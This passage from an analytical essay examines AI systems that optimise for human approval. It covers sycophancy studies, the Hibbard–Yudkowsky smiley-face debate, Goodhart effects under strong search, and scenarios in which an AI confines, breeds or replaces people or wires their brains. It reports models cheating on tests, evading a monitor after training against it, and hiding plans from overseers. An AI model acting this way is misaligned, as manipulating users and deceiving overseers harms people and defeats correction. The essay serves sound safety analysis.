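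In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their own values.

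Part of that split follows from the method, because the researchers often identified the second kind of harm by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation won't rate it highly. But the method doesn't explain why people, on average, gave favourable ratings to conversations that had made their beliefs less accurate. A system that learned from those ratings would learn to avoid harm that people notice, but would have no reason to avoid harm they don't notice.

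These figures support only limited conclusions. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, the users who give ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed users who later expressed regret elsewhere or never came back. Their AI classifier agreed with human judges to within one level in over 95 percent of cases, but that isn't a demanding test on a four-level scale. Many users had also asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner or a message to send, and some may like to defer.

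Cases with at least moderate potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise came around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### A change that outlasts the system

Detecting lasting change requires a study that follows people over time, and the strongest available one concerns political opinion. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

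Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who didn't. Some of their opinions also became more conservative. For example, 41 percent of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 percent of those who didn't. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations.

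People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, showed no comparable change. One explanation is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the switch. The formal result about permanently changing people depends on a change that can't be undone, and this lasting effect is the closest example from a field experiment. But seven weeks is too short to show that the change was permanent. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have differed from those who had kept the default, and that alone could have made one group more responsive.

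The experiment also cannot show that optimising for engagement caused the shift. It tested X's whole ranking system, which promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and a platform can have aims besides engagement.

No study has yet measured the complete loop, in which a system changes people and then gets more of the response it is optimised for. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement and opinions both changed, but not that the change in opinions increased engagement. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered people expected to return, but didn't check whether they did, or whether they had become harder to satisfy with honest advice. To test the loop, researchers would have to change some people's tastes, wait, and then compare how those people and an unchanged group responded to the same system. Ethical approval for such an experiment would be hard to get,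 which may be one reason there is so little evidence.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Researchers found no sign of some effects that worried readers might expect. In the seven-week experiment on X, turning the algorithmic feed on or off didn't change which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side or how satisfied they were with life. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, this changed what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The X experiment suggests caution about that result, because an algorithm could have changed people years earlier and turning it off might not change them back. Still, turning the algorithm on didn't change party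 identification either, so at least some attitudes don't seem to change within seven weeks.

Companies also correct for flaws in raw user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So the preference model did not have the bias found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't discourage disempowering answers either.

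By the Sunday after the April release, early use and feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI, though users' reactions had also helped cause it. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. OpenAI then committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to holding back a model that behaved badly even if users seemed to like it.

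OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Companies have commercial reasons to want this, because a subscriber who feels manipulated may cancel, and they may not regain users' trust once they lose it. Measuring long-term satisfaction would also catch many cases like the message that a user regrets sending.

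But measuring long-term satisfaction would do little for users who come to hold false beliefs. Most of those whom Sharma and colleagues identified went on believing and expressed no regret, so they might report being just as satisfied six months later. Measuring over a longer period also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people, as the formal models predict. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs up for most users, but a worse one for the few whose judgement the system has already altered.

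Another check is that users can leave, but this restrains a company only where people dislike what is happening to them. Nearly a quarter of the participants in the X study had opted out of the algorithmic feed before it began. Among these users, 82 percent of those who moved to the algorithm during the study used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make Twitter users happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they reasoned that platforms select for what brings people back. The posts it chose made readers feel more of all four emotions. Participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the flattering adviser.

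### If nobody could correct the system

OpenAI withdrew the update despite the favourable ratings that had led to its release. Its staff had a different idea of what a good assistant is like, and they had the power to act on it. Williams and colleagues could tell that their chatbots had gone wrong only because they judged the conversations by something other than the ratings. A system that pursued approval for its own sake would have no second standard, and if no one could control it, the people who objected to its conduct would matter to it only because they gave it low scores.

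That is a reason to expect today's failures to persist in a system that nobody could correct, but it doesn't show how large they would become. The experiments used small models and weak optimisation methods. Williams and colleagues relied on random variation to discover new behaviour, and when they tried to optimise over up to ten steps of conversation, the training became too unstable to increase the harm much. A stronger system might find far more effective ways to manipulate people, or it might be so much better at honest help that it would gain less from manipulation. Present studies can't show which is more likely, and extending their percentages to a superintelligence would be guesswork.

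Present systems also have only words and rankings to influence people with. A person can close the app, ask a friend or remain unpersuaded, and in the studies above most people's opinions did not change. That resistance depends partly on having other sources of information and other people to talk to, and a system that had taken over could control both.

The experiment with the susceptible 2 percent had the same kind of limit. The researchers set the number of easily led users, and the chatbot couldn't change it. Its best option with independent users was to give them good advice, so it did. No experiment has yet tested whether a model that could make independent users dependent would learn to do so.

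## Whether a system that understands smiles would accept imitations

Today's chatbots can get approval only from people. A system with its own factories could also build things that smile, and would have a reason to do so if their smiles counted toward its goal. Many people find this idea silly because they think an AI able to build such things would surely know that they weren't happy people. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised that objection in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2003. Hibbard ended the dispute in 2012 by admitting a mistake, though not the one they had mostly argued about.

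### The proposal and the mannequins

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that powerful AIs should love people. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he imagined a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Instead, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's actions and unhappiness discouraged them. Hibbard already saw that an AI told to maximise average happiness might do better if unhappy people died, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

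Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaces the mannequins with tiny smiley faces that cover the solar system. In a book chapter Yudkowsky circulated in 2006, the faces are the size of molecules and fill the galaxy.

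Hibbard (2003) replied on the same list that this described a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so it would learn a model of what makes people happy. The model would link happiness with family, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and develops richer feelings about her as it learns. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

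Human development shows that a mind can start from simple rewards and come to care about a person, but not that every intelligent learner would. A child who knew everything about her mother could in principle still want only the warmth and the milk, and value her mother only as their source. A richer model of the world improves an AI's predictions, but the AI's values become richer only if something in how it learns causes that.

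### Telling things apart and counting them

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on his chapter. Hibbard (2006) wrote that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smiley faces. In his public *Reply to AIRisk*, he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they made the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

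An AI's abilities may be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AIs to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such failures. Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell real smiles from imitations, and added that an ordinary neural network could too. A program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their ones and zeros, but whether either is a good example of a smile depends on the rule someone applies to it. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that examples alone can't determine that rule.

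Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about an army that wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the rest perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests, because the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found a source for the story and says it may not be true. He wrote to Hibbard that people who call the network stupid for detecting cloudy days would have called it stupid for detecting tanks if the army had wanted a cloudy-day detector.

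The same thing can happen with smiles. Suppose a trainer wants an AI to value the smiles of living people and labels some pictures accordingly. Two rules fit all the labels:

| Picture | Trainer's label | "A living person is smiling" | "A face has an upturned mouth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker smiling | yes | yes | yes |
| Her son smiling | yes | yes | yes |
| The baker frowning | no | no | no |
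| A boat | no | no | no |
| A smiling figurine | none yet | no | yes |

More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times more likely it is under one than the other. Both rules predict every label here equally well, so that factor is always 1. A learner that starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the living-person rule will still have those odds after a million smiles and frowns. But if the trainer's labels are right 99 percent of the time, a single figurine labelled "no" would multiply the odds by 99, to 396 to 1.

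Yudkowsky (2006) objected that showing the AI figurines as counterexamples would correct only the cases its trainers can produce or imagine. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with molecular faces, so nobody punishes it for doing so. By the time it can, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the number of faces. In *Magical Categories* he added that new technology creates cases on which the old examples have no bearing. An AI couldn't learn from photographs of living and dead ancient Greeks whether it was murder to withdraw life support from Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was ever in that condition.

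Yudkowsky then supposed that the training had worked, and that the AI's idea of a smile covered exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would still want only smiles, and he imagined it wiring someone's face into a permanent smile and making copies. An AI could therefore end up producing stand-ins in two ways. It may learn a broader category than its trainers had in mind, or it may learn exactly the category they taught, which may leave out what they cared about. More accurate recognition of smiles helps only with the first problem.

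Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that intelligence is largely the ability to form reliable deep abstractions, so a very intelligent machine would see past the surface of a smile. Yudkowsky replied that this weakened Hibbard's case. If the AI had learned to value smiles and could tell them apart from happiness, it would go on pursuing smiles. He also doubted that there is one correct abstraction to find, since an apple can be classed as a red thing, a product of evolution or an item for sale.

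Another commenter questioned why the young AI would behave well. It could get far fewer smiles by pleasing its programmers than it could manufacture later. If it understood its situation, its main reason to please them would be to keep them from interfering. A test of whether it accepted figurines might then show only that it knew which answer the testers wanted.

### Learning from human agreement

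Hibbard's best reply drew on a change he had made to the proposal in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), where he no longer fixed the AI's idea of happiness in advance. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. A second set would learn how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. Hibbard also gave heavy weight to long-term happiness, and counted people who had died as maximally unhappy so that the AI wouldn't benefit from killing unhappy people.

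Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. The AI would now need examples of human agreement, and tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

Hibbard (2006) replied that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of words, which works well enough for them to know what others mean. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn those classifications too. It would disagree with some people about borderline cases, as people do with one another, but hardly anyone disagrees about whether a molecular smiley face is a human being.

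The 2004 design also has a defence against the speakers, because its recogniser consults people it already recognises, and they would say that a speaker isn't one of them. The recogniser could correct its first mistake, which the original hard-wired version could not. But the part of the AI that acts would gain whenever the recogniser became more lenient, so it would have a reason to influence the people the recogniser consults. Suppose there are ten of them, and a newcomer counts as human if most of those already recognised say so. The AI has to win over six people to admit its first stand-in. Each stand-in can then vote for the next, and once there are eleven, they can outvote all ten people.

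The design therefore works as long as the AI can't manipulate the people it learns from. Developers today are roughly in that situation and can add new examples and retrain a model that goes wrong, but Hibbard meant the design for a superintelligence.

### Whether such a system would contradict itself

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) raises a different objection, that the whole scenario is incoherent. The paper discusses Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces and an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore points out that any real AI would know it could be wrong, because its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its knowledge goes out of date, and it has to cut its calculations short at some arbitrary point. He argues that the story works only if the AI replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it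 that the drip conflicts with what they intended and that a design error of this sort is exactly the kind of mistake it knows it can make.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that no coherent system could treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing how fallible it was. An AI built that way would notice the conflict and redesign itself to consider more of the context.

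He is right about one kind of AI. Suppose its goal is to produce whatever the programmers meant by a smile, and it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they meant only living people. It can get ten more smiles from people, or make 1,000 figurines. Its expected scores are:

- get people to smile: 10
- make figurines: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200
- ask the programmers, then do whichever they meant: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208

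Asking is the best option, as Loosemore would expect, and it usually leads the AI not to make the figurines. But the margin is uncomfortably thin. If the AI lost more than 8 smiles by waiting for an answer, it would make the figurines without asking, even though it thought they were probably worthless.

If the goal is simply upturned mouths, the programmers' answer has no effect. The AI compares 1,000 upturned mouths with 10, and what the programmers tell it about their intentions is true but doesn't change that comparison. The AI can have all the humility Loosemore wants about whether its factory will work or its sums are right. But the mistake the programmers are pointing to is the goal itself, and the AI can agree that they never intended this goal without wanting a different one. Similarly, people use contraception even though they know that natural selection favoured reproduction.

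Evidence from current models supports this. In METR's tests, o3 acknowledged that its plan to cheat wasn't what the user intended. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, the model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number presumably knew which numbers are odd. Cheating on a programming test is much less extreme than rebuilding the galaxy, and the cause may be a habit rather than a goal. But neither model had to resolve a contradiction before acting against an intention it understood.

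Loosemore also argues that the stories assume an unlikely kind of machine, a "Canonical Logical AI" that stores knowledge as explicit statements and maximises an explicit goal. In his alternative, huge numbers of simple elements settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so no single badly worded goal can control the system. He counted about seven billion examples of this second kind with general intelligence, namely people, and none of the logical kind. Language models have since turned out to be much closer to the kind he favoured, which makes a disaster caused by one line of faulty code less likely and fits the view that models have a mixture of drives. However, o3 cheated even though it is also a model of this kind.

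The two also disagreed about a safeguard that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before asking, when the point of the check was to ask first. Loosemore is right if the check is a rule against acting without permission, since rewiring somebody is an action. But if the AI's goal is to have satisfied programmers, Yudkowsky is right, because rewiring them would achieve it. Christiano's approval-directed agent differs in the same way from an agent that tries to cause approval.

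A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Loosemore took the examples too literally. The commenter argued that designers could guard against dopamine drips or any other particular disaster, but not against every disaster they had failed to think of. This is a fair defence of the examples, but it makes the warning harder to test, because no list of averted disasters could count against it.

### Faces, noses and neural networks

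When Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued, nobody could check how well a large network would learn an idea such as happiness. By 2022 there was some evidence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) disputes the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI which learned them with one part missing would produce something terrible. Grace compares values to faces, which are fragile in the same way because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, and points out that networks that learn to generate faces still include the nose.

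Critics answered that generating a typical face is a different task from finding the most facelike thing possible. A generator draws from the range of faces it has seen. An AI with a goal searches for whatever scores highest, and the image that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face. One critic said the result would be interesting only once that image did look like a face. Another pointed out that the most probable essay, according to a language model, is one word repeated, though the same model writes good essays when it isn't asked for the most probable one.

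Defenders of the comparison replied that a face generator set to its most typical internal values produces an ordinary human face. They also said that Grace had never claimed a face detector would hold up under such a search. She argued that networks learn complicated things without leaving out an essential part, and the evidence supports this.

A better objection to the comparison is that labels for happiness are less reliable than labels for faces. People recognise faces almost perfectly, but nobody recognises happiness that well, let alone a good future. If raters sometimes mistake a forced smile for a happy one, a network that learns to predict their labels will do best by learning what looks happy to raters, mistakes included. An AI that pursued "looks happy to a rater" could fill the world with scenes that would convince a rater who watched for fifteen seconds, even if nobody ever watched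 them.

The participants also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. Some insisted he had always said that the AI would know what people want but not care. Others pointed to *Magical Categories*, where he says the real problem is "communication" and doubts that labelled examples could ever convey a category like "good". He mocked the idea that a network could learn to play chess from records of winning and losing games. Networks trained on game records now play competently, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a network to judge positions. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how much networks can learn from examples, and Hibbard's confidence that machines would learn human classifications looks better founded now than it did in 2006.

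In the 2022 discussion, one of Yudkowsky's defenders could still say that GPT-3 gave incoherent answers about happiness. He expected an AI to understand the idea properly only once it was too powerful for anyone to change its goals. That part of the argument is now out of date, because developers have language models that grasp such ideas and can still be retrained. A later commenter on *Magical Categories* asked a language model whether filling the universe with molecular smiley faces would be good, and it said no. In the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, an AI classifier judged a subtler question, whether a chat might distort a user's beliefs, and its answers were usually close to those of human judges.

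But the model's answer about smiley faces is weak evidence about its goals. Another commenter observed that a system whose only goal was high ratings would give the same answer, because raters like it. The system has to know what people mean by happiness to give that answer, but it may use that knowledge only to predict them. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008. An AI that studies people in order to influence them needs a category for whatever wins their approval, including bribes and lies as well as good conduct. It doesn't need to work out what they would approve of if they knew the truth, because a truth they don't know doesn't affect what they do.

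### A good concept under a hard search

Suppose, then, that developers manage to make a learned idea of happiness into an AI's goal, and that the idea is nearly right. How near it has to be depends on how hard the AI searches. Imagine a recogniser that judges 999 out of 1,000 possible scenes correctly but mistakes the last one for a smiling person and scores it above every real smile. An AI that picks the highest-scoring scene will choose a mistake whenever it has found one. If it looks at n scenes at random, the chance of that is

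1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Scenes considered | Chance of choosing an imitation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The recogniser is equally accurate in every row. Its accuracy on ordinary scenes, which developers usually measure, is a poor guide to the results at the bottom of the table. The result depends on the imitations scoring higher than real smiles. If their scores were equal, the AI would have no reason to prefer the imitations unless they were easier to make.

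Most tests of present systems fall near the top of the table. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for example, chose among only 32 answers, and this had little effect on the share of disempowering ones. That is mildly reassuring about common flaws in the model, but a flaw as rare as the one in the example would turn up in only about 3 percent of such searches. Training searches much harder, because it tries a great many answers and builds on those that score well. In the work on gradient routing, a monitor detected cheating reasonably well until models were trained against it, when they learned to cheat in ways it did not detect.

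Çağatan and Zhao's tomato game is closer to the figurine case, since GPT-5-mini scored far better on making the tomatoes look watered than on actually watering them. Nobody had told it that the goal was to actually water them, so, like Yudkowsky's learner, it may have had two rules that fit the information it had.

No experiment has yet taken a model with a good concept of human happiness, given it that concept as a goal and let it search without limit. The closest results suggest that learned judges stay reliable when a system optimizes lightly against them but fail when it optimizes heavily. How much more optimization a better judge could withstand is still unknown. I expect it could withstand much more, but not as much as a superintelligence could apply by trying more scenes than any training run.

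*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that strange motives are a serious problem for systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, and that developers needn't build such systems. An AI that follows instructions in safe ways can remain safe with more errors in its values, which is a good reason to prefer that kind of AI. This is less reassuring if a system picks up a goal of pleasing people by accident, since nobody will have chosen how hard it pursues that goal.

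### The error that Hibbard conceded

In September 2012, Hibbard posted a short note on his website about the mistake in his 2001 article. By then he was proposing an AI that would value people's "long-term life satisfaction", which it would learn to recognise. He now accepted that such an AI would get the most reward by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on AI and to Daniel Dewey's work on value learners. He wrote that the smiley-face argument was now moot.

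The objection about smiley faces was moot as a criticism of the 2001 proposal, which failed whether or not the AI would accept imitations. Hibbard never accepted that the AI would mistake smiley faces for people, and his admission that the proposal was flawed doesn't require it. The case against the proposal is strongest if he was right that the AI could tell the difference. An AI that counted only real human satisfaction would have no use for figurines, so if satisfying people as they are was too hard, it would have to change them.

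An AI that accepts imitation smiles doesn't need people, while one whose goal requires real smiles has a reason to keep people alive and a reason to alter them. Making an AI better at recognizing real smiles prevents the first outcome but not the second.

In 2008, a commenter on *Magical Categories* said that tiny smiley faces were about the least plausible example Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested an AI that put a drug in the water supply and left everyone profoundly content. Yudkowsky's message of May 2003 had already mentioned a drug, euphoride, before it mentioned the mannequins. Hibbard had replied that an intelligent machine would know that drug addiction makes people unhappy. The machine would know this about people as they were in 2003, but the same might not be true if people changed.

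## Replacing, confining or breeding the people who respond

An AI whose goal counts only the reactions of real people could still keep just the ones who are easiest to please, house them using as few resources as possible, or raise a new generation that approves of everything. If its goal accepts stand-ins for people, it could build those instead. Some sources of approval take more resources to maintain than others, a difference missing from the hopeful argument that a capable system protects whatever its goal depends on.

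### What a reaction costs

Suppose an AI adds up the approvals it receives in a day. It has a daily budget B of energy, land and materials. Each responder costs c a day to maintain and gives a approvals in return. The AI can afford B/c responders, so

total approvals = B × a / c

The budget is the same whichever responders the AI chooses. To get the highest total, it picks the kind with the highest a/c, the number of approvals per unit of cost. Here are some invented figures, with a budget of 1,000,000 units:

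| Responder | Cost a day | Approvals a day | Approvals per unit of cost | Total for the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free person | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Confined and selected person | 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 million |
| Simulation | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

A free person has a home, work and friends, and gives approval when something pleases her, while a confined person does little except approve, about once a minute for sixteen hours a day. Simulating a person is an option only if the goal counts the simulation as a responder.

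The AI has no reason to keep a mixture of free people, confined people and simulations. The 100 units that support one free person produce 20 approvals, but would produce 20,000 if used for confined people and 100 million if used for simulations. Every approval adds the same amount to the total, so this comparison holds for the last free person as well as the first, and the AI keeps no free people.

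The invented figures could be badly wrong without changing this result. Even if simulations don't count, confined people give 1,000 times as many approvals per unit of cost as free people. To match them, a free person would have to live on a tenth of a unit a day, or approve of something every four seconds, day and night. Free people would also match them if the goal valued willing approval 1,000 times as highly as forced approval.

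A free person also burdens the AI beyond her need for food and housing. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* points out that people at liberty might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Keeping them alive also limits how much energy the AI can generate, because it mustn't overheat the Earth. These burdens all belong in c.

Confinement reduces the resources each person uses, while breeding raises the number of approvals each person gives and may also reduce the resources they use. Replacement can do both, by much larger factors. An AI could use one of these methods without the others. If it bred people who were delighted ten times as often but let them live freely, each would give 200 approvals for 100 units of resources, or 2 per unit instead of 0.2. So an AI that never confined anyone would still have a reason to fill the world with people unlike anyone alive now.

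### An average, or enough from each named person

If the goal is the average approval per responder, the resources needed for each responder hardly matter, because the AI needs only one. A single confined person who gives 1,000 approvals produces an average of 1,000. Adding one free person who gives 20 reduces it to 510. The AI does best with one extremely enthusiastic responder, and it can use its remaining resources to make that responder even more enthusiastic. This goal gives the AI a strong reason to get rid of nearly everybody, and less reason to find ways to confine people using few resources.

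If the list of people is fixed at the start, as Hibbard proposed, and the dead count as zero, the AI no longer gains by killing the free person. It would keep her alive, but it would still gain by changing her.

Now suppose the AI's only goal is to get at least 20 approvals a day from each of ten named people. Letting them live freely uses 1,000 of the million units. Confining them would save 950 units, which matters only if the AI has another use for those units. This is the first version of the goal that the AI could fully achieve while leaving people as they are.

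But people aren't perfectly reliable. Say a free person falls short of 20 approvals on one day in 1,000, because she is ill or in a bad mood, and a confined person on one day in a million. The chance that all ten meet the target every day for a year is:

- free: 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 percent
- confined: 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 99.6 percent

An AI that maximises its chance of success will confine the people who respond, even though they meet the target on almost every day without being confined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher summarises for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. An AI that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep making more to reduce the tiny chance that it miscounted.

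A designer might respond by asking for only a 95 percent chance of success. Bostrom replies that the AI needn't reach 95 percent in a way people would find natural. In the example, leaving the ten people alone wouldn't give a 95 percent chance anyway, since that would require each person to fall short no more than about once in 71,000 days.

The designer could avoid this by allowing a few bad days a year, so the details of the target matter as much as how modest it is. The goal also covers only ten people, so the AI has a reason to keep anyone else only if the ten would approve less without them.

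### Bostrom's smiles and electrodes

In Bostrom's best-known examples, the AI keeps the people and changes what their bodies do. He imagined an AI with the goal "make us smile". Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes him as saying that the AI could "paralyze human facial musculatures". This would keep people smiling all day, whereas telling jokes is slow and doesn't always work.

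Danaher also describes a version in which the designers forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the designers instead ask the AI to make people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each correction rules out one method, and the AI switches to another that still satisfies the literal instruction.

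These methods raise a in the formula as high as a human body allows, and they make c easier to lower. A person whose brain is constantly stimulated smiles as much in a storage unit as in a house, so an AI whose only goal was smiles would have no reason to provide the house.

A misaligned AI may not need to keep whole people either. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, describes an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure. It fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keeps dosing them with chemicals that induce bliss. Legs, memories and language take resources to maintain and add nothing to the total pleasure. If the goal is pleasure, and not a person who feels it, the AI can use its resources most efficiently by keeping only the smallest part of a person that still counts toward the goal.

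In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom also imagines an AI that wants to make one particular person happy, the sponsor of its project. At first it can do this only by being useful. It answers questions well, has a delightful personality and makes money, and it pleases the sponsor more as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more fully and reliably. If people could still stop it, the AI might hide the idea until they couldn't.

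The AI keeps the sponsor alive because nothing can replace him, but it keeps him as what Bostrom calls "a grinning idiot". Even a goal that made one living person indispensable would protect only the parts of that person it referred to.

Danaher admits that he doesn't know whether an advanced AI would make such outlandish outcomes likely, or what standard of plausibility to apply to them. His uncertainty about the details seems right, but the examples do show that "make us smile" and "make us happy" permit results that nobody who used those words would want. They provide no evidence about whether training would give an AI a goal that matched the words and nothing else.

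### Four versions of Mink

In the first version of Yudkowsky and Soares's toy example, the chatbot Mink cages people, which corresponds to the "confined" row of the table. In the second version it turns to artificial partners, and in the third to strings of nonsense. These provide something like engagement more strongly or with fewer resources.

In a fourth version, which Alexander's *Book Review* also retells, Mink comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones. Alexander compares this to the peacock's tail, a useless ornament that sexual selection produced even though it takes a lot of energy to grow. The preferred reaction has changed, so someone who had worked out how to produce delight with the fewest resources would have solved the wrong problem. The efficiency argument still applies, but it now points to whatever gets angry using the fewest resources.

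While Mink is weak, its makers can't tell these versions apart. To keep the company happy, Mink tells them it wants to have good conversations, and it may even believe this. Alexander compares it to a woman who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants ordinary things.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book spends more than 1,400 words on Mink and its makers, in a chapter that offers almost no empirical research. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They argue that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because it can shape a brain only through the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare training to upbringing, since a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very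 probably condemn it too. They conclude that you do get what you train for.

This is a reasonable criticism of the second, third and fourth versions, which depend on training going wrong in strange ways. It is less reassuring about the first, because a company that trains an AI to maximise engagement, and succeeds, has the Mink that builds cages. Barnett and his colleagues could answer that AIs also pick up ordinary human attitudes from their training, and that few people who enjoy company would cage their friends to get more of it. They also expect developers to find and correct problems while AIs are still too weak to resist. These answers rely on the AI caring about something besides engagement, or on people being able to correct it.

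### Hens, cattle and synthetic meat

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the efficiency argument without a formula. It asks whether an AI that loved symmetry would keep people because they are fairly symmetrical and manufacture a lot of wheels. The supplement uses symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, which makes wishful thinking easier to notice.

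Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons to think an AI that valued symmetry wouldn't keep people as they are. It could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a person. If its idea of symmetry somehow favoured human beings, it could still clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones. Once it had those, letting them run around would waste space. They conclude that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them that way.

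For approval, the first reason applies only if the goal accepts stand-ins, but the other two apply either way. Someone who hopes that the goal alone will protect ordinary people has to explain why today's population would be the best available source of approval, and why leaving those people free would be the most efficient way to keep it.

Farming provides examples of each step, including caged, fast-laying hens. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some chickens bred for meat now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers often know their animals better than poultry farmers do, but they still decide which ones mate, because the farm's future profits depend on the calves. Several startups are now trying to make beef without cows, since cattle need a lot of land. If the startups succeed, farmers will have little reason to keep most of their cows.

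A farmer can do all of this without disliking animals, simply because he wants the product and has found a cheaper way to get it.

Locking people up is normally a terrible way to win their sincere approval. An AI whose goal requires sincere approval would therefore have less reason to cage people as they are, and more reason to produce people who approve of living in cages. Dogs may be a better comparison than hens, because people bred dogs partly for their affection, while a hen lays eggs whatever she thinks of the farmer. Many dogs live comfortably, but their owners usually care about them, and the AI may not care about anyone.

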